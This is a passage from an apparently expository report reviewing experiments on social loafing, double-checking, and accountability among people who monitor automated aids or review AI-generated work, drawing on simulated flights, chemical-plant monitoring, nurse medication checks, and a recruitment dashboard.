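The model's breadth is also a weakness. Shepperd and Taylor say that this kind of framework appears able to explain virtually every loafing study. They also allow value to include a sense of duty, enjoyment or the respect of others. With so many possible values, it's hard to think of a result that would prove the model wrong. Harkins makes a narrower and riskier prediction, that people without a standard will loaf even when their work carries their name, and his experiments mostly support it. A checking process is best designed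 using both accounts. Reviewers need a standard for their work and need to see that their findings change something.

### When evaluation makes work worse

More effort doesn't always mean better work. In 1988 Bartis, Szymanski and Harkins asked some people for as many uses as possible for a common object and others for uses that were as creative as possible. Evaluation helped those aiming for quantity, but those aiming for creativity did better when their ideas went into an anonymous pool. Shepperd cautions that lower quality needn't mean lower effort, because worry about evaluation may interfere with creativity in people who are trying hard.

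Task difficulty can also reverse the effect. In Jackson and Williams's 1985 study, people worked on computer mazes, and pooling their scores lowered performance on the easy mazes but raised it on the difficult ones.

Social facilitation research has found a similar pattern. People perform well-practised actions better when others are present, and unfamiliar ones worse. Psychologists disagree about why. Seitchik et al. (2016) reviewed theories of how presence and evaluation affect performance and concluded that researchers were no closer to isolating the process than they had been 100 years earlier.

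In his "mere effort" account, Harkins proposes that evaluation makes people want to do well, and that this strengthens whatever response comes to them first. Their performance improves if that response is right and gets worse if it is wrong, unless they realise it is wrong and have the time and means to correct it.

### What kind of task is checking?

Some checking is much like the vigilance task. A reviewer who confirms that dates match, totals add up and cited cases exist knows what an error looks like and mainly has to keep looking. Most of these errors get through because nobody looked, so evaluation should help.

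Other parts of reviewing resemble a difficult maze. Deciding whether an argument holds, or whether a program will fail on an unusual input, takes skill that effort can't replace, and the pressure of an individual score might make it harder. Finding omissions may take something like creativity, because the reviewer has to imagine what a document should contain but doesn't. Scoring reviewers by the number of problems they find could lead them to look for easy ones instead of asking what is missing.

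How much people loaf on tasks that call for judgement is also uncertain. Barefoot and colleagues found no clear-cut loafing in two studies of decision-making. Their results are a reason not to assume that a 38% drop in the number of uses people think of for a knife would mean a 38% drop in the errors reviewers catch, though they don't show that reviewers never loaf.

The mere effort account also suggests that if a fluent, well-referenced AI-generated paragraph makes acceptance a reader's first response, evaluation could strengthen the urge to accept it. Reviewers can correct for this if they know that fluent text can be wrong and have time to look up the sources, but four minutes for a forty-page file is too little time, however much they care about their score.

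## The Berlin experiments: pairs of people monitoring automation

People who review AI-generated work usually check something that is mostly right, which is quite different from shouting or listing uses for a knife. Psychologists in Illinois and Berlin ran experiments that were closer to this kind of review. Their volunteers, working alone or with a partner, watched an automated system that rarely made mistakes and had to notice when it did.

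### A co-pilot who made no measurable difference

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the University of Illinois at Chicago, Skitka tested whether a second crew member makes omission and commission errors less likely. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They completed simulated flights on a computer, steering with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and indicated which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

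The aid failed to announce six events, which gave each crew six chances to make an omission error. It also gave six wrong instructions, each a chance to make a commission error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

Missing 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, and a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six events on average. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop that large.

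This looks like loafing, but Skitka could not confirm it, because the study recorded what each crew did, not what each member looked at. One randomly chosen member of each pair was the pilot and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. When a pair missed an event, the co-pilot might have been leaving the monitoring to the pilot, working on the multiplication problems, or trusting the aid as much as the pilot did. Some co-pilots may even have noticed a problem and said nothing.

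Skitka also told some students in training that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed half the crews the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the usual training), but the teaching had no effect on omissions. A form that orders reviewers to check carefully may therefore achieve little, although nobody in this study was held accountable for ignoring the order.

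### A chemical plant on a screen

Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin measured how much each person checked the automation. They hid the information needed for checking behind buttons, so the computer could count each person's clicks.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe the 2016 version of the simulation in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. The participant plays a control-room operator at a chemical plant and has three jobs to do at once. The first is to order chemicals, which involves doing subtractions within a ten-second limit. The second is to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The third is to monitor an automated system that diagnoses the state of one reaction chamber after another and proposes what to do about it.

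The system might report that a chamber's temperature is high and that the system will lower it. Two measurements define each possible state, and the operator can click a button to see the raw data for each. Only opening both relevant measurements counts as a full cross-check. If the data contradict the diagnosis, the operator should switch the chamber to manual control. An operator who clicks on nothing for five seconds can no longer check the chamber, because it disappears and another soon replaces it.

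Skipping a check therefore takes no effort and leaves more time for the other two jobs. Many reviewers are in the same position when they can approve a document with one click and have other work waiting.

Cymek and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Domeinski and others that used a task of this kind. People who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automation made significantly fewer cross-checks than those who believed they were working alone, and they were more likely to make omission errors. But the study did not compare a pair's combined checks with one person's, and people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

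The 2016 experiment compared people who monitored a system alone with people who believed a partner was monitoring the same system. Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, each went through 144 monitoring trials in about 48 minutes. Those with a partner met them and then sat next to them, with a movable wall in between. They could not talk, and neither would know what the other had found. The researchers told them that only the team's performance would be evaluated, and that if one partner detected an error, the trial would count as correct for both.

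| | Full cross-checks out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| Both members of a pair combined | 125 |
| Two independent people, each checking 85 | 119 |
| Two independent people, each checking 112 | 137 |

The first three rows are results and the last two are calculations. Members of pairs made about 25% fewer full checks than people working alone, a statistically significant difference (F(1, 34) = 4.89, p = .03). Someone who makes 85 checks skips about 41% of the trials. If two such people chose independently which trials to skip, both would skip about 17%, leaving 119 trials checked by at least one of them.

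The real pairs did slightly better than that. They missed trials because each partner skipped too many, not because both skipped the same ones. If each partner had put in as much effort as someone working alone, the pair would have checked about 137 trials. Instead, pairs made 11% more checks than one person did, a difference that was not significant (F(1, 34) = 1.91, p = .18).

That comparison is only weak evidence that pairs have no advantage. The degrees of freedom suggest that the researchers counted each pair's score twice, once for each member, so there were probably only about nine pairs. An experiment of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

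The change over time is more worrying. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while members of pairs checked slightly less. Pairs were ahead of single operators for about the first eight minutes, but then lost most of their lead. An organisation that tries double checking for a morning might therefore overestimate its benefit.

Adding still more people could make monitoring worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, who was writing about nuclear security. If each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three still outperform one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

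Participants who had worked in pairs later reported about the same motivation as those who had worked alone, and rated their own performance about as highly. A manager would probably have learned nothing by asking them whether they were still checking properly.

The automation never failed in this experiment because the researchers wanted participants to come to trust it, as people do with reliable systems at work. The results therefore show how often participants checked the automation, but not how many errors they would have caught.

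### What participants knew about the log

The pairs loafed even though the computer recorded every action by each participant in an individual log file. The researchers could see exactly who had checked what, and they had an objective standard for judging it.

Cymek and colleagues do not report telling participants about the log. Some may have guessed that the laboratory computer was recording their clicks, but members of pairs had also heard that only their joint result mattered. The experiment shows that recording people's work in the background does not prevent loafing when they have no reason to think that anyone will use the record. It can't show how participants would have reacted to a log they knew about.

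In an earlier Berlin experiment, people loafed less when told that their individual monitoring would be tracked. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, divided 46 people into three groups. The first group worked alone. The second believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process. The third believed this too, but was also told that the researchers would track each crewmate's monitoring and report back on it. The second group cross-checked significantly less than either of the others and was more likely to miss unexpected failures.

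However, participants learned both that someone would track them and that they would hear the result. An employer who announces that the system logs all activity is offering only the tracking, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

### Promising each person feedback

Dietlind Cymek's 2018 study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, is the most direct test of the remedy. In its two experiments, people again monitored and cross-checked automation while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others with a partner. Some of those with a partner were told that only the team's performance would be evaluated, while the others expected individual feedback after the experiment.

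The automation did fail this time, so Cymek could count missed failures as well as skipped checks. People who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, these pairs did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. Because both members made a full effort, these pairs did better than one person.

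If two reviewers work independently, a loss of 25% cancels out the second person's contribution only if someone working alone finds at least about 89% of failures. If people working alone found fewer than that, the pair's advantage could have disappeared entirely only if the partners tended to miss the same failures.

Cymek promised feedback for after the experiment, so nobody could use it to learn which failures they were missing or to correct bad habits. Any effect of the promise had to come from what people expected while they were working. This expectation is the fourth link between a name and effort, and the experiment supports the idea that it is the one that acts on effort directly.

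But the promise depended on the other links. The computer recorded what each person did, and the researchers knew when the automation had failed, so scoring each person was both possible and believable. Participants might have cared what the experimenter would think of their score, or wanted to know how well they had done. Harkins's experiments suggest that either motive could be enough to prevent loafing on a simple task.

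The comparison may also exaggerate how much a promise of feedback would change behavior at work. The pairs that loafed had been told explicitly that only the team's result would count. Few employers tell reviewers this, although reviewers may believe it if nobody mentions their individual work. A promise of feedback is also easier to believe for a single session than over months of work.

### Checking after someone else

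In the plant experiments, both partners monitored the system at the same time. Document reviewers more often work in sequence, and the second check may or may not be blinded.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments on sequential checks that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022. Participants did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. The second person could see the first person's ratings in only one of the experiments. The 2024 paper also reports two similar experiments with a single task, searching images for rare targets, meant to resemble reading mammograms.

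| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, chemical products (2022) | No sign of loafing | No sign of loafing |
| Nonblinded, chemical products (2022) | No sign of loafing | Checked much less than people working alone |
| Blinded, images (2024) | No sign of loafing | No sign of loafing |
| Nonblinded, images (2024) | Searched for longer than the second reviewer | Searched for less time than the first reviewer |

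In the nonblinded chemical experiment, the second reviewers received ratings from a partner who was nearly always right. They checked less and less over time, and they missed more of the defects their partner had overlooked than people working alone did. Cymek reports that they put no extra effort into the parallel task, so the drop in checking does not seem to have been a sensible shift of attention to tasks for which they alone were responsible.

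A second reviewer's effort seems to depend on how reliable the first one turns out to be. Cymek describes an older laboratory study in which second readers spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another experiment, people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for flaws. Telling them that an experienced colleague had gone first made no difference, perhaps because they soon saw that this colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. When most documents contain few errors, the second reviewer has little chance to notice that the first is unreliable, and so no reason to try harder.

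Blinding seems to solve this. Cymek had expected both reviewers in a blinded check to loaf, because neither would know the other's result and it would be hard to evaluate what each had contributed, but neither loafed. In the image experiment, people in blinded teams searched for longer and found more targets than people working alone, though they also raised more false alarms.

People in blinded sequences kept working, while people who monitored the plant together did not. Evaluation potential alone does not easily explain this difference, and neither does blinding, because partners in the 2016 plant experiment couldn't see each other's results either. One possible reason is that each person in a sequence completes a whole inspection, which may feel more like their own work than a share in watching a screen. The instructions may matter too, since the 2016 pairs were told explicitly that one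 partner's success would count for both. The image experiment may also have missed a little loafing by chance, because Cymek planned its sample to detect only large differences between groups.

Even nonblinded checks had some value, since teams found more defects or targets than people working alone in all four experiments. In the nonblinded image experiment, second reviewers spent less time searching than first reviewers but raised fewer false alarms, and the two groups did not differ in the number of targets they detected. The marks already on the images presumably helped. Letting the second reviewer see the first one's work might be reasonable for an organisation that suffers more from false alarms than from missed errors.

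Keeping a second check blinded is harder outside a laboratory. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on hospital practice, reports that only about 1% of the nurses' checks observed by Westbrook and colleagues were fully independent. In most cases, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second. The review recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. For an AI-generated report, the second reviewer would receive the unmarked report and its sources before seeing a colleague's comments.

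### A robot as the first reviewer

Many people who check AI-generated work have no human partner. They review output that the software itself, or another program, has already checked. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), another study from Berlin, tested whether people loaf in this position too.

The study's 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for faults such as cracked capacitors and scratches. In the team condition, they were led to believe that an industrial robot called Panda had already inspected the boards. They saw its red marks around defects and had to find any it had missed. In the other condition, they believed that Panda was working on a different set of boards, and they saw no marks.

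The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each board a person had looked at and for how long. Panda marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five in the last quarter.

People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while people working with the robot found 3.30, about 22% fewer. However, the researchers compared the two groups over the first three quarters of the session and found that they uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time on each board. Both groups also reported trying hard and feeling responsible for the task.

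The researchers suggest that people who worked with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an audit log would miss the problem, because it would have shown people in both groups opening nearly everything and spending a plausible amount of time on it. The groups differed only in their results on the five defects with known answers, and in a real factory nobody would have known about those defects.

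The same problem affects the full cross-checks in the chemical plant. Someone who opened both measurements had the necessary information on the screen, but may not have compared it with the diagnosis. If members of pairs also read less attentively, counting clicks would underestimate how much they loafed.

Besides loafing, the low-prevalence effect described in Cymek's 2024 paper could also explain the robot result. People who rarely find a target become more likely to overlook one. Those working alone had been finding defects throughout the session, while those in the team condition had looked at 240 images without finding a defect that Panda had missed. The effect could affect anyone who checks reliable work, whether or not they think of the machine as a partner.

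The statistical evidence is also modest. It rests on five defects per person, and the reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, where a two-sided test would give about .06. An earlier experiment found no difference in how many gift bags people filled with cotton balls when they worked alongside a robot rather than a human partner.

Working with the robot was still far better than working alone. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a person who kept those marks and found another 3.3 would end up with about 98% of the defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. A less attentive second reviewer may be acceptable when the first is this good, unless the few errors the machine misses are the dangerous ones.

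### Checking separately or together

Some second checks happen in conversation. McMullan and colleagues found independent checking more accurate than collaborative checking in a 32-minute rail-control simulation with two types of task. People were more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse and combine information. Interruptions were not associated with performance.

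The experiment compared one kind of pair with another, so it can't show whether either kind loafed. Independent checkers may have done better because neither could leave the work to the other, or because neither could talk the other out of a correct answer, and both explanations are reasons to keep checks separate.

In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched for quantitative studies from industries other than healthcare. They found nine, most of them only of fair quality. Two involved aviation, three chemical manufacturing and four proofreading or visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one.

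The review is less conclusive than it sounds. The chemical studies probably include some of the Berlin experiments, so the review is probably not entirely separate evidence. Its findings also don't fit all the Berlin results. Pairs had an advantage in 2018 when they expected individual feedback, and teams detected more than single reviewers in the sequential experiments of 2022 and 2024. Two people can do better than one, but apparently only under some conditions.

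### Students, short sessions and no real stakes

In the Berlin experiments where the participants' occupations are clear, almost everyone was a student. They received course credit or, in the 2016 study, could choose 15 euros per session instead. Nobody could lose a job or overheat a real chamber by missing a failure.

These conditions could make the experiments overstate or understate loafing at work. Students with nothing at stake may find it easier to stop checking than an engineer who knows the dangers of an overheated reactor. But people in a laboratory know that researchers are observing them, and they only have to keep up their effort for an hour or two. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes the robot researchers as expecting much greater losses of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek told Robohub that finding out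 would require field tests with skilled workers.

The randomised trial *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, did use skilled workers, though still in a simulation. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medication in pairs during two-hour sessions. They checked alone in one part of each session and made independent double checks in another. The researchers had planted errors in the medication sets.

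Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when they checked alone and 77.7% when they double-checked. Two independent checkers who each caught 66.3% would together have caught about 89%, so the second nurse added only about half the gain expected from independent checks. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medication.

The effect of double checks differed greatly with nurses' experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with double checks. Those with less experience caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with double checks, not a significant change. To measure loafing, the researchers compared nurses' performance alone with their performance as the first of two checkers. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors alone. Some may have been counting on a colleague to catch what they missed.

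So loafing also occurs among nurses, not just students who want to finish an experiment. The trial also casts some doubt on the reassuring results for blinded checks, because the less experienced nurses loafed even though they were supposed to check separately. However, two nurses in one room may find it harder to ignore each other than two strangers at separate computers.

The remedy has been tested much more narrowly. The 2013 and 2018 experiments that promised individual feedback came from one research group and used similar simulated monitoring tasks. Their results agree with each other and with Harkins's work, so the effect is probably real. But the nurses in the 2026 trial loafed without being promised individual scores, so the trial doesn't show whether such a promise would have made them check more carefully, or how many shifts the effect would have lasted.

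## Telling people they are accountable for checking an automated aid

An organisation needs a way to score reviewers' work before it can promise them individual feedback, but it can tell them in one sentence that they will have to explain how they checked. If this worked, it would be the easiest remedy for loafing, and any employer could add the sentence to the instructions for an AI tool.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, in *Check the box!* (2023), distinguish responsibility from accountability, though most people use the words interchangeably. Responsibility is the duty to get a task done, and people can take it on themselves. Accountability means having to answer to someone for the work, and it often comes from a law or an employer. Telling a reviewer "this report is yours" makes them responsible for it. Adding "on Friday you'll take me through how you checked it" also makes them accountable,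 because they know they will have to explain their checks to someone.

Kupfer and colleagues also explain why people who work with automation might need the reminder. Someone who shares a decision with a machine may feel less responsible for it and think less hard about it, much as they might when sharing it with a colleague.

### Flying with an aid and nobody to answer to

Skitka's NASA report shows how people treat an automated aid when nobody makes them accountable. Besides the crew study, it describes a study in which 80 students completed the same kind of simulated flight alone. Half had the automated aid, and half had only the gauges and the map. Each student dealt with 100 events over eight flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. As in the crew study, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

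Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Neither group had any prompt for these events, so the students with the aid had apparently stopped looking for themselves. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

They relied on the aid instead of looking for themselves even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Better information about its reliability would therefore probably not have been enough to make them check.

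The aid still improved students' results overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students who didn't, and over all 100 events they gave five more. Telling them to ignore the aid would have made their results worse. A good accountability instruction would have to keep the aid's benefit while getting people to notice its mistakes.

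### Accountable for what?

Much of the case for accountability as a remedy rests on an experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, which also used a simulated flight. They told participants in advance that they would have to answer for their work, and varied which part.

People who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. According to Kupfer and colleagues, they also verified the aid's advice more often. Accountability for other parts of the task did not bring the same improvement.

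The layout of the simulation suggests why. Steering takes constant attention, while a gauge needs a response only now and then. Someone who expects to justify their steering has good reason to watch the target and leave the gauges to the aid, so accountability for steering could even draw effort away from checking. The same could happen in an office. A reviewer who has to explain every late approval but never a missed error will probably put approving things on time ahead of checking them.

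The experiment probably understates the effect accountability could have in a workplace where nobody ever asks whether people check the aid. Kupfer and colleagues report that Skitka's team found it hard to create a group that felt unaccountable, because participants in an experiment expect to be evaluated anyway. On the other hand, expecting an interview an hour later is more vivid than expecting an annual appraisal.

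### Pilots who felt accountable

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a similar experiment with professional pilots, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave bad advice. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

The researchers also compared the pilots by whether they said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation. Those who said they did were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

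The researchers assigned the instruction at random, but not the feeling of being accountable, so the difference between people who felt accountable and those who did not does not show that organisations should make people feel accountable rather than just tell them that they are. Suppose that 10 of 20 pilots are meticulous and check nine warnings out of ten, while the other 10 check five out of ten, whatever anyone tells them. If eight of the meticulous pilots and two of the others say they feel accountable, the pilots who feel accountable will check 8.2 warnings out of ten on average and the rest will check 5.8, even though the feeling has no effect on anybody.

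Checking could also make pilots feel more accountable. A pilot who has just spent an hour cross-checking instruments may well conclude that they must take their accountability seriously. This is more likely because pilots may misremember how accountable they felt. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who described their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

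The pattern is probably not due to chance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, had reported it among both students and commercial pilots. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes it too, apparently in the same two samples. But finding the correlation in more people doesn't show that the feeling causes more checking. To show that, researchers would need an instruction that reliably strengthens the feeling, and would then have to find that checking increases too.

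One possible explanation for why the instruction didn't affect the pilots is that they already felt fully accountable, since their profession holds them to account every day. Students have much less at stake, so the same instruction could affect them more. If that is right, the remedy should work best on reviewers who have never had to answer for their checking, and an employer would probably gain little by repeating it to people who already answer for their work.

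### Soldiers on a screen and applicants on a dashboard

A study of simulated combat suggests that accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates searched a display to identify friends and enemies with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not accountable.

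The researchers take this to mean that accountability can offset the harm done by an unreliable aid. But each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, and groups that small can easily fail to show a real difference. An aid that is wrong four times in ten also gives people frequent reminders to distrust it. Reviewers of AI-generated work more often get few such reminders, because nearly everything they check is right.

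Kupfer and colleagues tested a reminder of responsibility in a simulated recruitment task. Their 93 participants, nine tenths of them full-time students, played HR professionals and used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They had up to ten minutes to choose the best five, first for the job of head of marketing and then for that of manager of a psychosocial facility.

The researchers had built three mistakes into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". The evidence of these mistakes was only on the applicants' own pages, which took a click to open from the opening screen.

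Everyone read how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. Its members were also told that they had to verify the ratings, were responsible for the decision, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

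| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The only statistically significant difference in these figures is that people who had read the warning opened more detail pages for the first job than people given basic instructions. For the second job, the warned group also spent significantly longer on transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations. People told they were responsible did not check significantly more than the basic group by any measure, and they chose no better.

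The responsibility group did say they felt more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues asked everyone how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law. The responsibility group averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale and the basic group 2.6. But only the responsibility group had read about that law, so the others had little reason to agree with a statement that mentioned it. The higher score may only show that people remembered their instructions. The result also suggests that self-reports are a poor way to find out whether accountability makes reviewers check, since the responsibility group's clicks showed no clear sign of extra checking.

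The null result has limits. Each group had only about 30 people, and those with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five right applicants, which left little room for improvement. People who opened more pages tended to choose better, so checking was probably useful, though conscientious participants may just have been more likely to do both.

People who read the warning checked more and rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72, but their choices were no more accurate. A manager who judged them by how much they checked or how confident they were would have wrongly concluded that their accuracy had improved.

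Much research on language models has tried to reduce over-reliance by changing what the user sees. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes work on explanations, expressions of uncertainty, and questions that prompt users to reason about an answer. Its own experiment compared people who used a language model with and without clarifying questions. Two of the three answers each person received failed to meet one of the requirements.

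It comes closest to discussing accountability where it cites earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice when checking was more worthwhile. An interview with a manager might make checking more worthwhile, but so might a small payment or a quicker way to look things up. The case for making people accountable for checking a chatbot's text still rests largely on experiments with gauges, combat displays and fictional job applicants.

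### Answering for the method or for the result

One explanation Kupfer and colleagues offer for their null result is that people in the responsibility group were accountable for the wrong thing. Psychologists distinguish between process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability, in which they answer for whether it turned out well. For example, a reviewer has process accountability if they have to show which sources they opened, and outcome accountability if they lose a bonus whenever a client finds an error.

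Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for the process, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. Their own participants read that they were responsible for "the selection decision", which sounds like an outcome, but they also expected questions about their reasoning, which sounds like process. The explanation therefore only partly fits.

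Researchers have often preferred process accountability because pressure for results can make people anxious without telling them what to do differently, like shouting at a baseball batter to get a hit. But most of the experiments behind this preference lasted a single session and used tasks for which the researchers already knew the best method.

A forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency gave people much longer to adapt. For ten months in 2014 and 2015, more than a thousand forecasters estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. There were 137 questions, and people could update their estimates until each answer was known. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be accountable for process, outcomes, both or neither.

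Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for process, who had to explain their thinking, shared information that was more useful to others.

Reviewers should not simply be held accountable for results, because most of the errors they miss never come to light. In the tournament, every forecaster could be scored because every question eventually had an answer. Without planted test items, reviewers who are accountable for outcomes answer only for the errors that happen to cause trouble, and a careless reviewer with easy documents can look better than a careful one with hard documents.

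When nobody knows the right answers, process accountability may be the only practical kind. But people can start to treat the procedure as the goal. A reviewer who has ticked every item on a checklist can defend an approval that turns out badly, even if the checklist never covered the part of the document that was wrong.

Whether people look for the right answer or for one they can defend also depends on who will ask them to justify it. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarises Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the research on this, which found that accountability generally helped most when people learned of it before they decided and when the audience was unknown.

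The timing matters because someone who has already decided tends to look for arguments to support the decision. It also matters whether people know the audience's views. If they do, the easiest way to satisfy the audience is to agree with it, whereas people who don't know its views have to prepare for objections from any direction, which means thinking about the evidence. Lerner and Tetlock also thought that the audience should care about accuracy, know the subject reasonably well and have a legitimate reason to ask.

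If a manager has made it clear that an AI-drafted report must go out by Friday, a reviewer who answers to that manager can defend a quick approval more easily than a long list of doubts. A reviewer who answers to a compliance department that has just been through a scandal may find it safer to flag everything. Neither the manager nor the department gives the reviewer much reason to work out which passages are wrong.

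Wilkins objects that most people at work know who will judge them. That is true, but a reviewer can know which manager will ask the questions without knowing what answer the manager hopes to hear. An organisation could help by having someone with no stake in the deadline ask about the check.

Wilkins's own experiment shows that accountability can change what people do without improving the result. Forty students played a 16-minute game in which they ran a hospital alongside another run by a computer agent. Half read during training that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had prevented data collection, and Wilkins left an unplugged drive next to the computer to make the story believable.

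Players who expected an interview lent the agent an average of 13.9 doctors, nurses and surgeons, while the others lent it 9.25. As a result, the agent treated more patients and the players treated fewer. Together the two hospitals treated 137.6 patients when the player was accountable and 135.8 when the player wasn't, a difference that chance could easily have produced.

Wilkins interprets the lending as a sign that accountable players were more engaged with the system as a whole. They may also have lent to avoid having to explain why they hadn't helped. The game involved cooperation rather than checking, but a reviewer could similarly add comments that will look good in an interview but find few errors.

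Accountability can also make it harder to learn from a mistake. Experiments with novice pilots in simulators and an analysis of real incidents in a NASA database found that, after a close call, pilots who answered to supervisors in their organisation were less likely to consider how they could have reduced the danger by acting differently. Reviewers who expect blame for a missed error may similarly focus on explaining why anyone would have missed it, so they might check harder next time without getting better at checking.

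### Blame for errors that nobody could have caught

When an organisation makes a reviewer accountable for an AI system's output, it also decides in advance who will take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to a failure absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

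Expertise is not much protection against being misled by an automated aid. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

Experiments on blame suggest the worry is realistic. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The human's teammate was either another person or an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which member caused the mistake.

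On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI rather than a person. They did so even when they imagined being that human. In the first study, people rated their own responsibility at 47.8 when they imagined working with an AI and 40.8 with a person. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as bound by its instructions, which leaves the human as the one who could have acted differently.

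This seems to conflict with the idea that people feel less responsible when they share a decision with a machine, but both could be true if people rely on the machine while they work and recognise their own part only after something has gone wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues measured responsibility for imagined mistakes, not how carefully people check beforehand, so a reviewer who would accept the blame for a mistake may still skim the work.

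Some advice about managing AI would make it easier to blame the reviewer. The blog post *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that a named person approve every high-stakes action, with a log of who approved it and when. It also recommends showing approvers the AI's confidence level, partly because this creates evidence of what they knew when they approved. Confidence levels may well help reviewers decide where to look. But if the AI marks half of its output as doubtful and the reviewer has time to check only a tenth of it, the log will record that the reviewer knew about the doubts but not that there was too little time to resolve them.

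But the people harmed by a bad decision also have a claim to fairness. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that over-reliance on automation has hurt bystanders as well as users, in cases ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. A job applicant whom a dashboard wrongly rejects cannot inspect the ratings, and may have no protection if nobody holds the recruiter accountable for checking them. Kupfer and colleagues likewise cite the view that human oversight requires actively assessing the machine's result, not passively approving it.

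Holding a reviewer accountable is therefore fair only to the extent that the reviewer could have found the errors. In Skitka's simulation, the gauges were always correct and visible, and students without the aid caught almost all of the events that students with it missed. In the recruitment experiment, participants could see the evidence with one click. A reviewer who gets ten minutes to approve a long AI-generated report with no sources has no comparable way to check it.

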